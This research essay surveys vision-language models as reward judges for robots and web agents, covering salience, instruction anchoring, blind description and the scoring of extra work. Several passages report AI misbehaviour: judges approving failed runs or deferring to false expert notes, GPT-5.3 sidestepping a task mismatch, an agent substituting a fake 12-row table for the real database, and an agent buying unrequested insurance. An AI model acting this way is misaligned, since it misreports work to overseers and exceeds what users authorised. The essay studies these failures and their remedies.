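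A strong prior can also lead the judge to give the robot too much credit. If the instruction was to rinse the mug and the recording ends with the mug under a dry tap, the judge may still name rinsing as the goal, because that is what usually happens next. The robot would then receive full reward even though it did not rinse the mug.

A judge that prefers short descriptions makes different errors, because it drops any condition that the trajectory didn't test. If there were no good knives on the counter, the judge would shorten "load the dishwasher but leave out the good knives" to "load the dishwasher".

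The best prior for training is the actual frequency of each instruction in the training set, which the people running the training can count. If half of the instructions in the tap example were tap checks, a judge using those frequencies as its prior would no longer favour rinsing, but it would still be wrong half the time.

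## What does a vision-language model notice in a trajectory, and what does it miss?

A prior can only rank goals that the judge has thought of. If a vision-language model watches the robot put the mug in the sink but overlooks the running water, it is unlikely to consider the goal "put the mug in the sink and turn on the tap". Salience, or how readily an observer notices and names one thing in a scene rather than another, therefore determines which goals the prior can rank.

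A judge that answers "put the mug in the sink" may have seen the running water and decided that it didn't matter, or may have missed it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Asking "Is the tap running?" helps to separate these cases. If the judge gets this right, it was able to see the water but left it out of its answer. The question can also prompt a false yes, so it needs testing on videos in which the tap is off.

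### Four chances to lose an event

An event can affect the inferred goal only if it passes four steps: the frames given to the model show it, the model recognises it, the model's description includes it, and it isn't lost when the model condenses that description into a single goal. If the chances of passing these steps were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 (invented figures), about 30% of events would pass all four. A neural network doesn't keep these steps neatly separate, but they are useful for sorting errors.

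Many models receive only a sample of the frames. At one frame per second, a spoon that takes 0.4 seconds to fall from a counter will usually hit the floor without any frame showing it in the air. The model then has to notice the spoon on the floor, if the camera shows the floor.

In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They made 2,190 simple animations, gave them to Gemini 3.6 Flash at one frame per second, and asked it to count events and list when each occurred.

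| Event | Correct counts | Events recovered at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| a change of state that stays visible | 37.1% | 48.1% |
| a ball hitting a wall | 19.6% | 31.5% |
| a brief blink | 6.4% | 13.8% |

The animations differed in other ways too, so persistence may not explain the whole gap. In videos with at least five events and at least 2.5 events per second, the model recovered only 18.1% of the events.

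Extra frames solved only part of the problem. Supplying four frames per second raised bounce-counting accuracy from 19.6% to 29.3%. Supplying three frames around every bounce raised it to 68.6%, but this also revealed where the bounces were and hinted at their number. Even with this help, the model almost never counted correctly when there were ten or more bounces.

Recognition can fail even when the frames are good enough. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), people corrected six models' captions of 196 short clips. In one clip, a person cleaned a tiled wall with a cloth. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's two hands for two people and described them squeezing and twisting the cloth together. A judge working from that caption would have had little chance of naming the right goal. In 12.8% of all captions, the models mistook something about the camera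 or the framing, such as a pan or a cut, for an event in the scene. This could be a particular problem with a robot's wrist cameras, which move whenever the arm does.

A model's wording can add things that didn't happen. Schuler, Dewald and colleagues (2026), in *From the Laboratory to Real-World Application*, tested SmolVLM2, a model small enough to run on a mobile robot, on 2,817 five-second clips, and 65.4% of its descriptions were correct. It used "sitting down" for both sitting down and standing up. When a whiteboard was in view, the model tended to make it part of the action, and it described a person climbing a ladder as standing on the ladder and writing on a whiteboard. Larger models may be less prone to this error, but in a kitchen it could lead a model to describe any scene with a visible sponge as washing-up.

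Such habits may come partly from training data. According to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), the captions in ActivityNet Captions, a dataset of about 20,000 videos, mainly describe what people do. A model trained on captions like these might learn not to mention a tap left running.

Checking only a model's summary can miss omissions in its more detailed descriptions. Khedia's annotators checked each model's one-paragraph overview of a clip, then its separate descriptions of each part. They found important omissions in 11.5% of the overviews, but in 17.9% of captions when they checked part by part. The part-by-part rate ranged from 13.9% for Kimi K3 to 23.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover only events central to the clip, so omitting a fallen spoon would probably not have counted.

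Models may also report what usually happens instead of what happened. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), models watched cooking videos with the steps out of order and often chose a caption with a more plausible order than the one on screen. When shown a blank video, most of the models still picked the usual procedure instead of declining to answer. In these cases, the model relied on its prior in place of evidence it didn't use or didn't have. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for such omissions and inventions, inserts extra events into videos and checks whether captions mention them. It generally doesn't penalize missing colours, so a model could do well on it and still miss that the mug was red.

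### Near misses and hidden objects

A judge also has to tell a finished action from one that almost worked. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 50%. The models did well when the movement of an object revealed the outcome. On assembly tasks, where success depended on close physical contact and a peg that stops just short of its hole looks very much like one that has gone in, no model scored above 60%.

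Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best model's average by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Some of the sources had also recorded force or sound, which can reveal contact that a camera misses, but the benchmark used only images. A camera can also miss events without visible motion, such as a hob heating up without glowing.

Vision-language models can also miss small differences in the final state. *Guardian* (2025), a model trained to detect robot failures, caught 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which it handled the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 5 out of 5, although the last frame showed the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

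When a model misjudges a run, the error often favours the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical tasks, cites a judge that passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tended to interpret unclear evidence as success, and that more reasoning didn't fix this. The models in their benchmark were given the instruction, which may have contributed to the bias.

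Training on a particular robot can help a lot. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records and tested it on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm. The judge saw ten frames of each attempt, plus final frames from other cameras where available, and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. This accuracy may not carry over to other robots. FailBench tested other specialised failure detectors, but not RoboJev, on data from varied sources, and they all did worse overall than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

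Objects that go out of sight are even harder to track. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 could follow a ball hidden under one of several cups through five swaps, but it was right only 34% of the time after 16. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) identifies three kinds of error in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning about videos. The model sometimes missed straightforward events or confused similar objects. Less often, it recognised every event but failed to update its account of the scene's current state. A judge with these weaknesses might detect that a robot had put a mug in a cupboard but lose track of which mug it was.

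### When the apple is only in view

Salience can also distort a reward when the judge doesn't have to name a goal. TOPReward, introduced by Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, gives a model the video so far and a statement that the robot in it completes the instruction. The reward is the log-probability that the model would continue with the word "True":

rₜ = log p("True" | first t frames, instruction).

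The model needs no extra training and doesn't have to write a score, which many open models do badly. Repeating the calculation for longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve. The rank correlation between the score and time averaged 0.94 on 497 successful attempts, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. An earlier method that asks the model to write progress scores for shuffled frames reached 0.32 with the same judge.

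A score could rise steadily over time regardless of the instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore tried instructions from other tasks, and the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04. This shows that the instruction matters, but not whether the model understood the action, because an instruction from another task may name objects that aren't in the video. Their comparison of 150 successful and 129 failed attempts is more informative. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a score that combined the "True" and "False" probabilities with a direct yes-or-no question ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time.

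They also tried rewarding the likelihood of the instruction itself, as FoMo rewards do. They report that this worked less well but give no figures. They suspect that the model assigns a high probability to the name of any object that appears in the video. If the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" would become likely as soon as an apple comes into view, whether or not the robot peels it.

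Some invented probabilities show how large the effect could be.

| What the video shows | "peel" | "apple" | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| no apple | 0.02 | 0.01 | −8.52 |
| an apple that nobody touches | 0.04 | 0.50 | −3.91 |
| a robot peeling an apple | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.43 |

Here, having the apple in view earns about 65% of the possible increase. If the apple is equally visible in every attempt, this bonus makes no difference to GRPO, which compares attempts with their group's average. The bonus becomes harmful when the policy can control it, for example by pointing a wrist camera at the apple.

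### Telling the model what to ignore

One possible remedy is to tell the model which parts of the scene matter. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, training simulated robots from videos that mostly lacked action labels. They started with a method that infers each action from what changes between frames. That method failed almost completely when unrelated videos played behind the robot, because the background was changing too.

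They replaced the method's usual target, the next image, with a vision-language model's internal representation of that image. Their best prompt, out of eight, was an instruction to focus on the robot arm and the task's object and not to describe the background. With that prompt, the success rate was up to six times the original method's. This figure measures the benefit of the whole approach, not of the prompt alone, because the original method didn't use a vision-language model.

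InstructBLIP, from 2023, produced more useful representations than the much newer Gemma-3. The test didn't use the models' captions, so it doesn't show which model writes better ones.

A blind judge can't use the winning prompt unchanged, because it names the task's object, which gives away part of the instruction. "Focus on whatever the robot handles" would reveal less, but the judge would still have to decide what counts as background, and it might include the fallen spoon.

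A narrower question can also lead a model to omit important things it would otherwise report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measured this with 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, GPT-4o mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, it mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 53%. The effect varied widely between models and was minimal in some. In a separate test with 24 cases, a second pass with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. A judge could likewise answer a narrow question about the robot's goal and then an open one about anything else that happened, though this requires a second query.

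### Asking what the robot touched

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) replaces free description with a tightly constrained question. Its method is meant for robot policies that nearly always fail. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group score 0, none is above average, so the policy learns nothing. The method looks for something that a failed attempt did accomplish and trains the policy on that as an extra task.

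It works in four steps:

1. If a group's average reward is below 0.8, the method picks one of its failed attempts at random.
2. A vision-language model receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene. It checks whether the gripper touched anything, using signs such as an object tilting or its shadow changing. If it finds no contact, it answers "Nothing" and the method discards the attempt.
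3. Otherwise, the model writes one instruction of fewer than 20 words for what the robot did, in terms of the listed objects.
4. In a separate query, the model compares the first and last frames of every attempt in the group and decides whether the robot carried out the new instruction. "Yes" earns 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.

The prompt for the last step includes the warning that "narrating a plausible sequence of events is not evidence of completion". All the attempts in a group share the new instruction, so GRPO can compare their rewards.

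For example, a real robot that was supposed to put a green container in a bowl kept grasping a roll of tape. Ordinary training counted these attempts only as failures. Learning from Hindsight could relabel one as "move the tape to the bowl" and use it to teach the policy which object was the tape. After 160 attempts, the robot's success rate at the original task rose from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Xu and colleagues trained each method only once, however. In simulation, the method matched GRPO's best performance with about a fifth as many attempts, averaged over four sets of tasks.

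On one set of simulated tasks, removing the judge's object list, its "Nothing" option or its "unsure" option reduced the gains. Xu and colleagues explain that the labels became less consistent without the list, that the judge labelled idle attempts as successes without "Nothing", and that unclear videos received firm but possibly wrong rewards without "unsure". Random rewards gave little benefit. In another test, shuffling the new instructions between groups, with everything else unchanged, reduced a policy's success at closing a microwave from 94% to 0%, so the labels have to match the behaviour.

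The extra tasks don't have to match the original goal. "Pick up the tape" and "put the tape in the bowl" can both be useful, and the reward for the original task still comes from the simulator or a person. A goal-inference reward would be a harder test of the same judge. The judge in Learning from Hindsight also isn't blind to the original goal, because its prompt includes the original instruction and tells the judge not to copy it.

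### What an object list leaves out

The list limits which objects the judge can name, but not what it can describe happening to them. In one simulated task, the instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the judge's label was "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". Both objects were in the scene, but no pouring occurred. A list wouldn't have prevented the whiteboard error either, since the whiteboard was in the room.

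Listing objects also doesn't help the judge choose among the goals that a trajectory fulfils. Even with the mug, cupboard, sink, spoon and tap all listed, the judge could still name any of the 31 goals that the mug trajectory fulfils.

The contact check also has gaps. If the mug in the robot's hand knocks the spoon off the counter, the check misses it because the gripper never touches the spoon. A robot waiting for a kettle to boil touches nothing, so the right answer under the prompt's rules is "Nothing", even if the robot was told to wait.

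A simulator can list every object automatically, but in a real kitchen a person or another vision model has to write the list. If that model misses a clear glass on the counter, a judge restricted to the list can't name any goal involving the glass.

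## What changes when the judge is told the instruction?

A list of objects gives a judge a hint about where to look. The instruction is a much stronger hint, because it is also the answer the judge should give if the robot succeeded. Someone who knows that the task was "put the red mug in the sink" will check the mug's colour and ignore the spoon. But that person will also expect to see the mug in the sink, even if it slips and lands on the draining board.

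Instruction anchoring is a judge's tendency to read a trajectory as carrying out the instruction that came with it. A fully anchored judge would repeat the instruction whatever the robot did, so every attempt would get the full reward and the policy would learn nothing. Partial anchoring weakens the training signal. Suppose successes should get a reward of 1 and failures 0, but the judge repeats the instruction after 40% of failures. Failures then get 0.4 on average, and the difference in average reward between successes and failures shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

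Hiding the instruction can also make success harder to judge. Memmel and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick out a particular book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A describer who doesn't know the task might call it "the book with an orange spine", which wouldn't show whether the robot had picked the right one.

### The instruction as evidence of intent

There is nothing wrong with using an instruction to work out what a cooperative agent is trying to do. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, built a Bayesian model of this. A human and a robot move through a maze of locked doors to fetch one of four coloured gems, and the human makes one request at the start. The model treats the pair as a single agent with a shared goal g and a joint plan π for reaching it:

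P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π) × P(actions | π).

GPT-3, a language model, estimates P(u | π), the probability that someone with plan π would word their request as u. The last factor is the same kind of likelihood as in inverse planning.

The requests were about keys and doors, so they didn't name the gem. In one maze, the human could reach the green gem without help, the red gem was closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were closer to a blue door. When the human asked the robot to unlock the blue door, both the model and the people watching favoured the yellow and blue gems as the likely goals before anyone had moved.

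Ying and colleagues showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom saw the requests. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| Observer | Before any action, no request | Before any action, with request | At the end, no request | At the end, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Model | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The request more than doubled the probability of the true goal before the pair had done anything. That helps an observer infer the pair's goal, but a reward computed the same way would give a robot credit for standing still. The calculation assumes that the pair's plan fits the request. A reward is supposed to test whether a half-trained robot's behaviour fits its instruction, so it would be circular for the judge to assume that it does.

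Suppose a blurred video shows a mug near the edge of a sink, and the images are four times as likely if the mug missed the sink as if it went in. A judge starting from even odds would put the probability of success at 20%. A judge that is told the instruction, and expects robots to follow instructions nine times out of ten, would put it at 69%. That is correct if this policy succeeds nine times out of ten, but if it succeeds once in ten attempts, the right figure is about 3%. The judge should therefore start from the policy's success rate, which it can't learn from the instruction. The instruction is also identical for all the attempts in a GRPO group, so it doesn't help the judge tell the successes from the failures.

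A starting assumption that raised the odds of every attempt equally would not change their ranking, but expectations can also distort how an observer sees each attempt. *One Step Ahead* (Hudson, Nicholson and colleagues, 2015) found this effect in people. Participants told an actor to "Take it" or "Leave it", then watched a hand reach for an object or withdraw from it. The hand vanished partway, and participants judged where it had last been. People tend to see a moving hand slightly ahead of its real position, and this error was larger when the actor followed the participant's instruction.

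The effect was small, but it appeared in all three experiments. It did not appear when participants only named the object (for example, "Glass" or "Cactus"). If vision-language models are similar, a judge could be told which objects are in the scene without much risk, as long as it isn't told what the robot was supposed to do with them.

### A shirt that should have been unfolded

In April 2026, Memmel and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 to provide rewards for a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", but the robot in the video was folding it. Without pointing out the mismatch, GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that gave higher rewards when more of the image had changed since the previous frame, so any movement counted as progress.

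This is a single example, and the model seems to have avoided the question rather than misread the video. The request's wording may also have contributed, since it presented the unfolding as a fact. Memmel and colleagues blame fine-tuning on human feedback, which they think makes models less likely to challenge a user's assumptions.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence. The researchers gave judges the task and the full trajectory for about 1,300 attempts at website and desktop tasks. They call the judges' tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". In a typical case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, clicked on the first result and put it in the basket. The judge approved the attempt, although the agent had neither compared prices nor checked out.

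### Deciding what success looks like beforehand

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias with a method called self-grounded verification. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such tasks. In a second call, it evaluates the whole trajectory with that description available.

| Judge | Failures caught, one step | Successes passed, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes passed, two steps |
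|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

The two weakest judges here detected considerably less than half of the failures, although the paper's summary puts failure detection "as low as 50%". The largest gain from the second step was 25 percentage points, for GPT-4.1 Mini. The judges also rejected more successes, but the improvement in failure detection outweighed this. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the difference in average reward between successes and failures rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

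The timing of the judge's account of the task matters more than its content. On the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures with ordinary judging and 49% when it wrote the account in the same call as its verdict, with the trajectory already in view. Splitting the same prompt into two calls, so that the model wrote the account before seeing the trajectory, raised this to 67%, and a special prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can see the trajectory tends to write expectations that the trajectory meets.

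*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the same problem. When one model call both writes and applies a scoring rubric, it tailors the criteria to what the agent did, so the paper's method writes the rubric from the task alone. Because nobody can foresee everything an agent will run into, the method marks some criteria as conditional and decides after the attempt whether they apply.

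Criteria written in advance can also be too strict, because language models often add requirements that the task never mentioned. For example, Andrade's two-step judge rejected some successful purchases in which the first search result happened to be the cheapest. The judge required the agent to check that it was the cheapest, but the benchmark's scoring program evaluated only what the agent bought.

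Other remedies were less effective. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts raised failure detection from 47% to 48%, and letting the judge search the web lowered it to 44%. Rescaling the judge's confidence scores barely helped, because 74% of the scores were in the top tenth of the range, where successes and failures looked alike.

For robot tasks, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses three expert demonstrations of each task to search for a better wording of the instruction. With the original wording, the judge often gave a reward before the robot had finished. The improved wordings listed conditions visible on camera, such as a white mug being "fully under the coffee machine", and reduced false positives to zero. Some described things that weren't in the scene but apparently matched how the model represented it, so a person reading the criterion might not recognise the task.

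Better criteria also helped agents that received a judge's feedback while they worked. On the website tasks, an agent's success rate was 45% alone, 46% with feedback from the one-step judge and 54% with feedback from the two-step judge. For a simulated robot that had to hang up a tool, the rates were 24%, 16% and 32%, in the same order. The robot made only 50 attempts in each condition, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

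All these judges saw the instruction at every step, so the results don't show how much of the agreement bias came from the instruction. The two-step method temporarily hides the trajectory, not the instruction.

### Describing the trajectory blind

D&A (Describe & Assess), the method that Memmel and colleagues proposed in November 2026, hides the instruction instead. It has three steps:

1. A model lists the objects in the scene, using both the instruction and the video.
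2. A describer receives the video and the list, but not the instruction, and writes a description of each sampled frame. Its prompt forbids any judgement about what the robot is trying to do.
3. An assessor receives the instruction and the descriptions, but not the video. It states what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then gives each frame a progress score from 0% to 100%. The score can fall if the robot undoes its work.

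If E is the object list, D the description and A the assessment, the reward for trajectory τ and instruction g is

r = A(g, D(τ, E(τ, g))).

The describer never names a goal, which avoids much of the underdetermination. In the mug episode, a good description would include the mug in the sink, the spoon on the floor and the running water. The assessor then only has to check whether the mug is in the sink.

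The assessor can't check anything that the describer leaves out. When a robot had to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee, the assessor needed the reading on the scale. The descriptions included it, and the assessor noted that the robot had stopped at 14.8 grams. The assessor still scored the attempt at 92%, which is reasonable for a measure of progress but generous for a task that specified an exact amount.

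Memmel and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm to "put the fruit in the bowl". The arm kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of a banana, and at first it succeeded only 10% of the time. D&A gave no reward for handling the cone, and the success rate rose to 100% after about 90 minutes of training. TOPReward, which scores the model's agreement with a statement that the robot completes the task, gave high rewards for both objects, and the success rate was 5%. But the two methods ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a blind description. D&A used Gemini 3 Flash, and TOPReward used an open model with 8 billion parameters because it requires token probabilities that Gemini 3 doesn't provide.

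A more informative test removed parts of D&A while keeping the same model. Its results are rank correlations between the judge's final scores and the true order of good, mediocre and failed attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

| What the judge does | Without a success criterion | With a success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| scores the video with the instruction in view | 0.486 | 0.561 |
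| describes the video blind, then scores the description | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| describes the video blind with an object list, then scores the description | 0.546 | 0.626 |

With a success criterion, hiding the instruction lowered the correlation from 0.561 to 0.457. Memmel and colleagues found that descriptions written without the instruction omitted important objects or made them impossible to identify. Adding the object list raised the correlation to 0.626. Most of that gain made up for the earlier drop, and the final correlation was 0.065 higher than with the instruction shown. In the paper's text, Memmel and colleagues report gains over the simplest judge of 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method, but the scores in their table give gains of 0.075 and 0.140.

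The test doesn't include a describer that knows the instruction, so some of the loss in the second row may come from replacing the video with text, which would discard details even if the describer knew the task. For the same reason, the benefit of blindness alone could be larger or smaller than 0.065.

D&A's advantage over direct questioning also depends on the model. It was smaller with GPT-6 Astra than with weaker models, though still substantial, and it disappeared on this benchmark with Gemini 4 Argon. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google had trained Gemini on the benchmark's data, since D&A did help it on a set of new videos.

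The object list draws on the instruction, so the describer is not completely blind to it. Memmel and colleagues argue that this is harmless as long as the list includes irrelevant objects and doesn't mark the relevant ones. But an entry such as "the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*" stands out in a list of shelves and tables. The leak matters more for a goal-inference reward, where the judge is tested only on naming the goal. If the list contained only a mug and a sink, the judge could guess the instruction without watching the video.

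### A judge that can check for itself

A false hint can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts directly in the agent's files or database. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges on five sets of computer tasks. Each judge could inspect the agent's full trajectory and use tools to investigate, in most cases by querying the database or running the code. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict first without a hint, then with a note in which a domain expert had supposedly reached the opposite verdict. A single false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

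The most common failure in the two Claude judges was over-trust, which accounted for 67% of the harmful changes in Sonnet 4.6 and 75% in Opus 4.7. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, then failed the agent anyway, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment".

Other judges more often invented a reason to agree with the note. After an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size, one judge decided that the agent had probably worked in a backup folder that the test wouldn't check. But the judge's own search had shown that the agent had used the right folder.

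Judges could also stop investigating too early. One agent was supposed to analyse a database with about 240,000 current salaries but instead made its own table with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge used its tools 30 times, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 uses and rated it 95% complete.

A false verdict is a stronger hint than an instruction, which only states what someone wanted. On four of the five sets, notes with a verdict of failure also did more harm than notes with a verdict of success, so this isn't simply a bias in the agent's favour. One result does apply directly to instructions. Telling the judge in a note that the agent had made a certain kind of error influenced it much more than asking it to check for that error. By the same logic, "Did the robot unfold the shirt?" should be a safer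 prompt than "Here is a robot unfolding the shirt."

Brown and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that told the judge, Sonnet 4.6, not to defer to any stated verdict. With this warning, the share of its correct verdicts that a note turned wrong fell from 18% to 5%. The share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. About a third of such corrections had come from better investigation, so the warning may have led the judge to ignore some useful hints along with the misleading ones.

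Over-trust also limits how much a blind description can help, because a judge can get every fact right and still abandon its conclusion when it learns what someone else thinks.

### What to withhold, and when

Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because a fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends that the examiner document the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, so that the suspect's print can't influence which features the examiner finds. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a stricter form of this procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. It limits how far examiners may revise their first description after seeing the suspect's print and requires them to record any changes.

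Applied to a judge, the same principle gives each step only what it needs.

| Step | What the model should see | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Write the success criterion | instruction and opening frame | the rest of the trajectory |
| List the objects | instruction and trajectory | nothing, but the list shouldn't mark the relevant objects |
| Describe the trajectory | trajectory and object list | instruction and success criterion |
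| Give the verdict | instruction, criterion and description | earlier verdicts on the same attempt |

D&A follows this order except that its assessor writes the success criterion after reading the description, in the same call as the scores. Andrade's results suggest that writing the criterion earlier would help, although D&A's criterion was useful even when written this late.

If the description lacks a detail that the criterion requires, the assessor can ask the describer a follow-up question. "What colour is the mug?" is better than "Is the mug red?", which suggests an answer. Dror similarly argues that witnesses should say whether they recognise anyone in a video, not whether they recognise a particular person. The original description should stay on file so that a later change of mind is visible.

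Some trained judges may not need these precautions. Chen's RoboJev receives the instruction and the frames together and answers true or false in a single pass. It learned from labelled examples, and its definition of success explicitly excludes attempts at the wrong task. It was highly accurate on the robot arm used to test it, so anchoring can have caused few errors there, but a judge without such training isn't similarly protected.

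In a goal-inference reward, the model that names the goal replaces the describer. An object list can still help it name the right things, but the list should be the same for every task in the same kitchen. The list would then show the judge that the kitchen has a mug, a sink, a spoon and a tap, without revealing which of them the instruction mentioned.

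## How should a judge score an agent that did more than it was asked?

Suppose someone tells a web agent to "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", as in the earlier example from Berkovitch and colleagues. A judge that hasn't seen the instruction might name any of these goals:

- purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh
- purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh and check return times
- purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh and buy travel insurance

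All three include buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, so they satisfy the instruction, but none of them matches it, because the instruction doesn't require taking the earliest train, checking return times or buying insurance.

The person who gave the instruction would probably see the three cases differently. The agent had to choose some train, so buying the earliest ticket was one way of doing the task. Checking return times was extra work, but harmless. The insurance cost money that nobody had agreed to spend. Only the last two are over-achievement, which means fulfilling the instruction and also doing things it didn't ask for. A judge that only compares goals can't distinguish the three cases, because in each one the inferred goal demands more than the instruction did.

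### Comparing the words

The table shows how each goal scores against the instruction. F1 is the word-overlap score from the mug example, calculated with and without articles. The last two columns show whether each goal passes the one-way and mutual tests of satisfaction.

| Inferred goal | F1, all words | F1, no articles | Satisfies the instruction | Each satisfies the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
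| purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh | 0.77 | 0.91 | yes | no |
| purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh and check return times | 0.75 | 0.71 | yes | no |
| purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh and buy travel insurance | 0.75 | 0.71 | yes | no |
| purchase a bus ticket to Edinburgh | 0.83 | 0.80 | no | no |

The goal with the earliest ticket shares five words with the instruction, and the two sentences have 13 words in total, so its F1 is 10/13, or about 0.77. The bus ticket also shares five words, but the total is 12, so its F1 is 10/12, or about 0.83. The wrong purchase therefore scores higher than any of the three that include the right one. FLIP, which rewards a text answer by the instruction it suggests, removes articles before computing F1. With articles removed, the earliest train scores higher than the bus,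 but the other two still do not.

The problem is general. If the instruction has n words and the inferred goal repeats them all and adds k more, then

F1 = 2n / (2n + k).

If an instruction has n words, a goal of the same length with one wrong word scores (n − 1)/n. When n is at least four, adding three extra words to a correct goal is enough to make it score lower than the goal with the wrong word, even though the wrong word may be the one that matters most.

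For text, this penalty is partly intended. Wang and colleagues include answers with unrequested content among the poor answers that FLIP can detect. But the F1 penalty depends on how many words it takes to mention the extra work, so return times and travel insurance lower the score equally because each takes two words.

One alternative is to measure only the fraction of the instruction's words, ignoring articles, that appear in the inferred goal. This gives 1 to all three train-ticket goals and 0.8 to the bus-ticket goal, but it also gives 1 to "cancel the purchase of a train ticket to Edinburgh".

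### Comparing what the goals require

A second model could ignore the wording and check whether satisfying one goal also satisfies the other. With one-way entailment, the reward is 1 if satisfying the inferred goal also satisfies the instruction. Mutual entailment also requires the reverse. Both tests reject the bus ticket, but when the inferred goal includes everything in the instruction and adds to it, the one-way test always passes it and the mutual test always fails it.

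The choice of test can greatly change a judge's apparent accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro's match rate on web recordings was 58% under the mutual test. Berkovitch and colleagues found that Gemini's goals tended to be more specific than the original task. If all its partial matches were of this kind, the one-way test would raise the rate to 80%. GPT-4's rate would rise less because its goals were often too general, and "purchase a ticket" doesn't satisfy "purchase a train ticket".

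The mutual test is too strict for training because an agent can't buy a ticket without buying a particular one, and the judge may mention any of that ticket's features. The one-way test is too lenient because an agent that bought a train ticket, a bus ticket and a plane ticket would pass it for three different instructions, even if it understood none of them.

### Should extra steps get full marks?

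A judge that sees the instruction doesn't have to compare two goals, but it still needs a rule for scoring extra work. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) studies models that watch a robot and estimate, from 0 to 100, how much of its task it has completed. The paper's method adds a planning loop to one of these models, RoboMeter. A vision-language model breaks the instruction into steps, RoboMeter scores the current step, and another vision-language model checks whether the robot has finished it. On 120 ordinary videos, the loop reduced RoboMeter's average error from 25.4 points to 9.3.

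The researchers also created 15 cases in which the video and the instruction didn't match. The table shows the average deviation from the score they considered correct.

| What the robot did | Correct score | ProgressCompass | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than asked (the video stops early) | the progress made so far | 7.3 | RoboMeter 32.7, TOPReward 50.3 |
| more than asked | 100 at the end | 15.8 | from 24.0 to 40.2 |
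| something unrelated | 0 throughout | 0 | VLAC 0.0, ProgressLM 25.4, TOPReward 32.5, Robo-Dopamine 49.1 |

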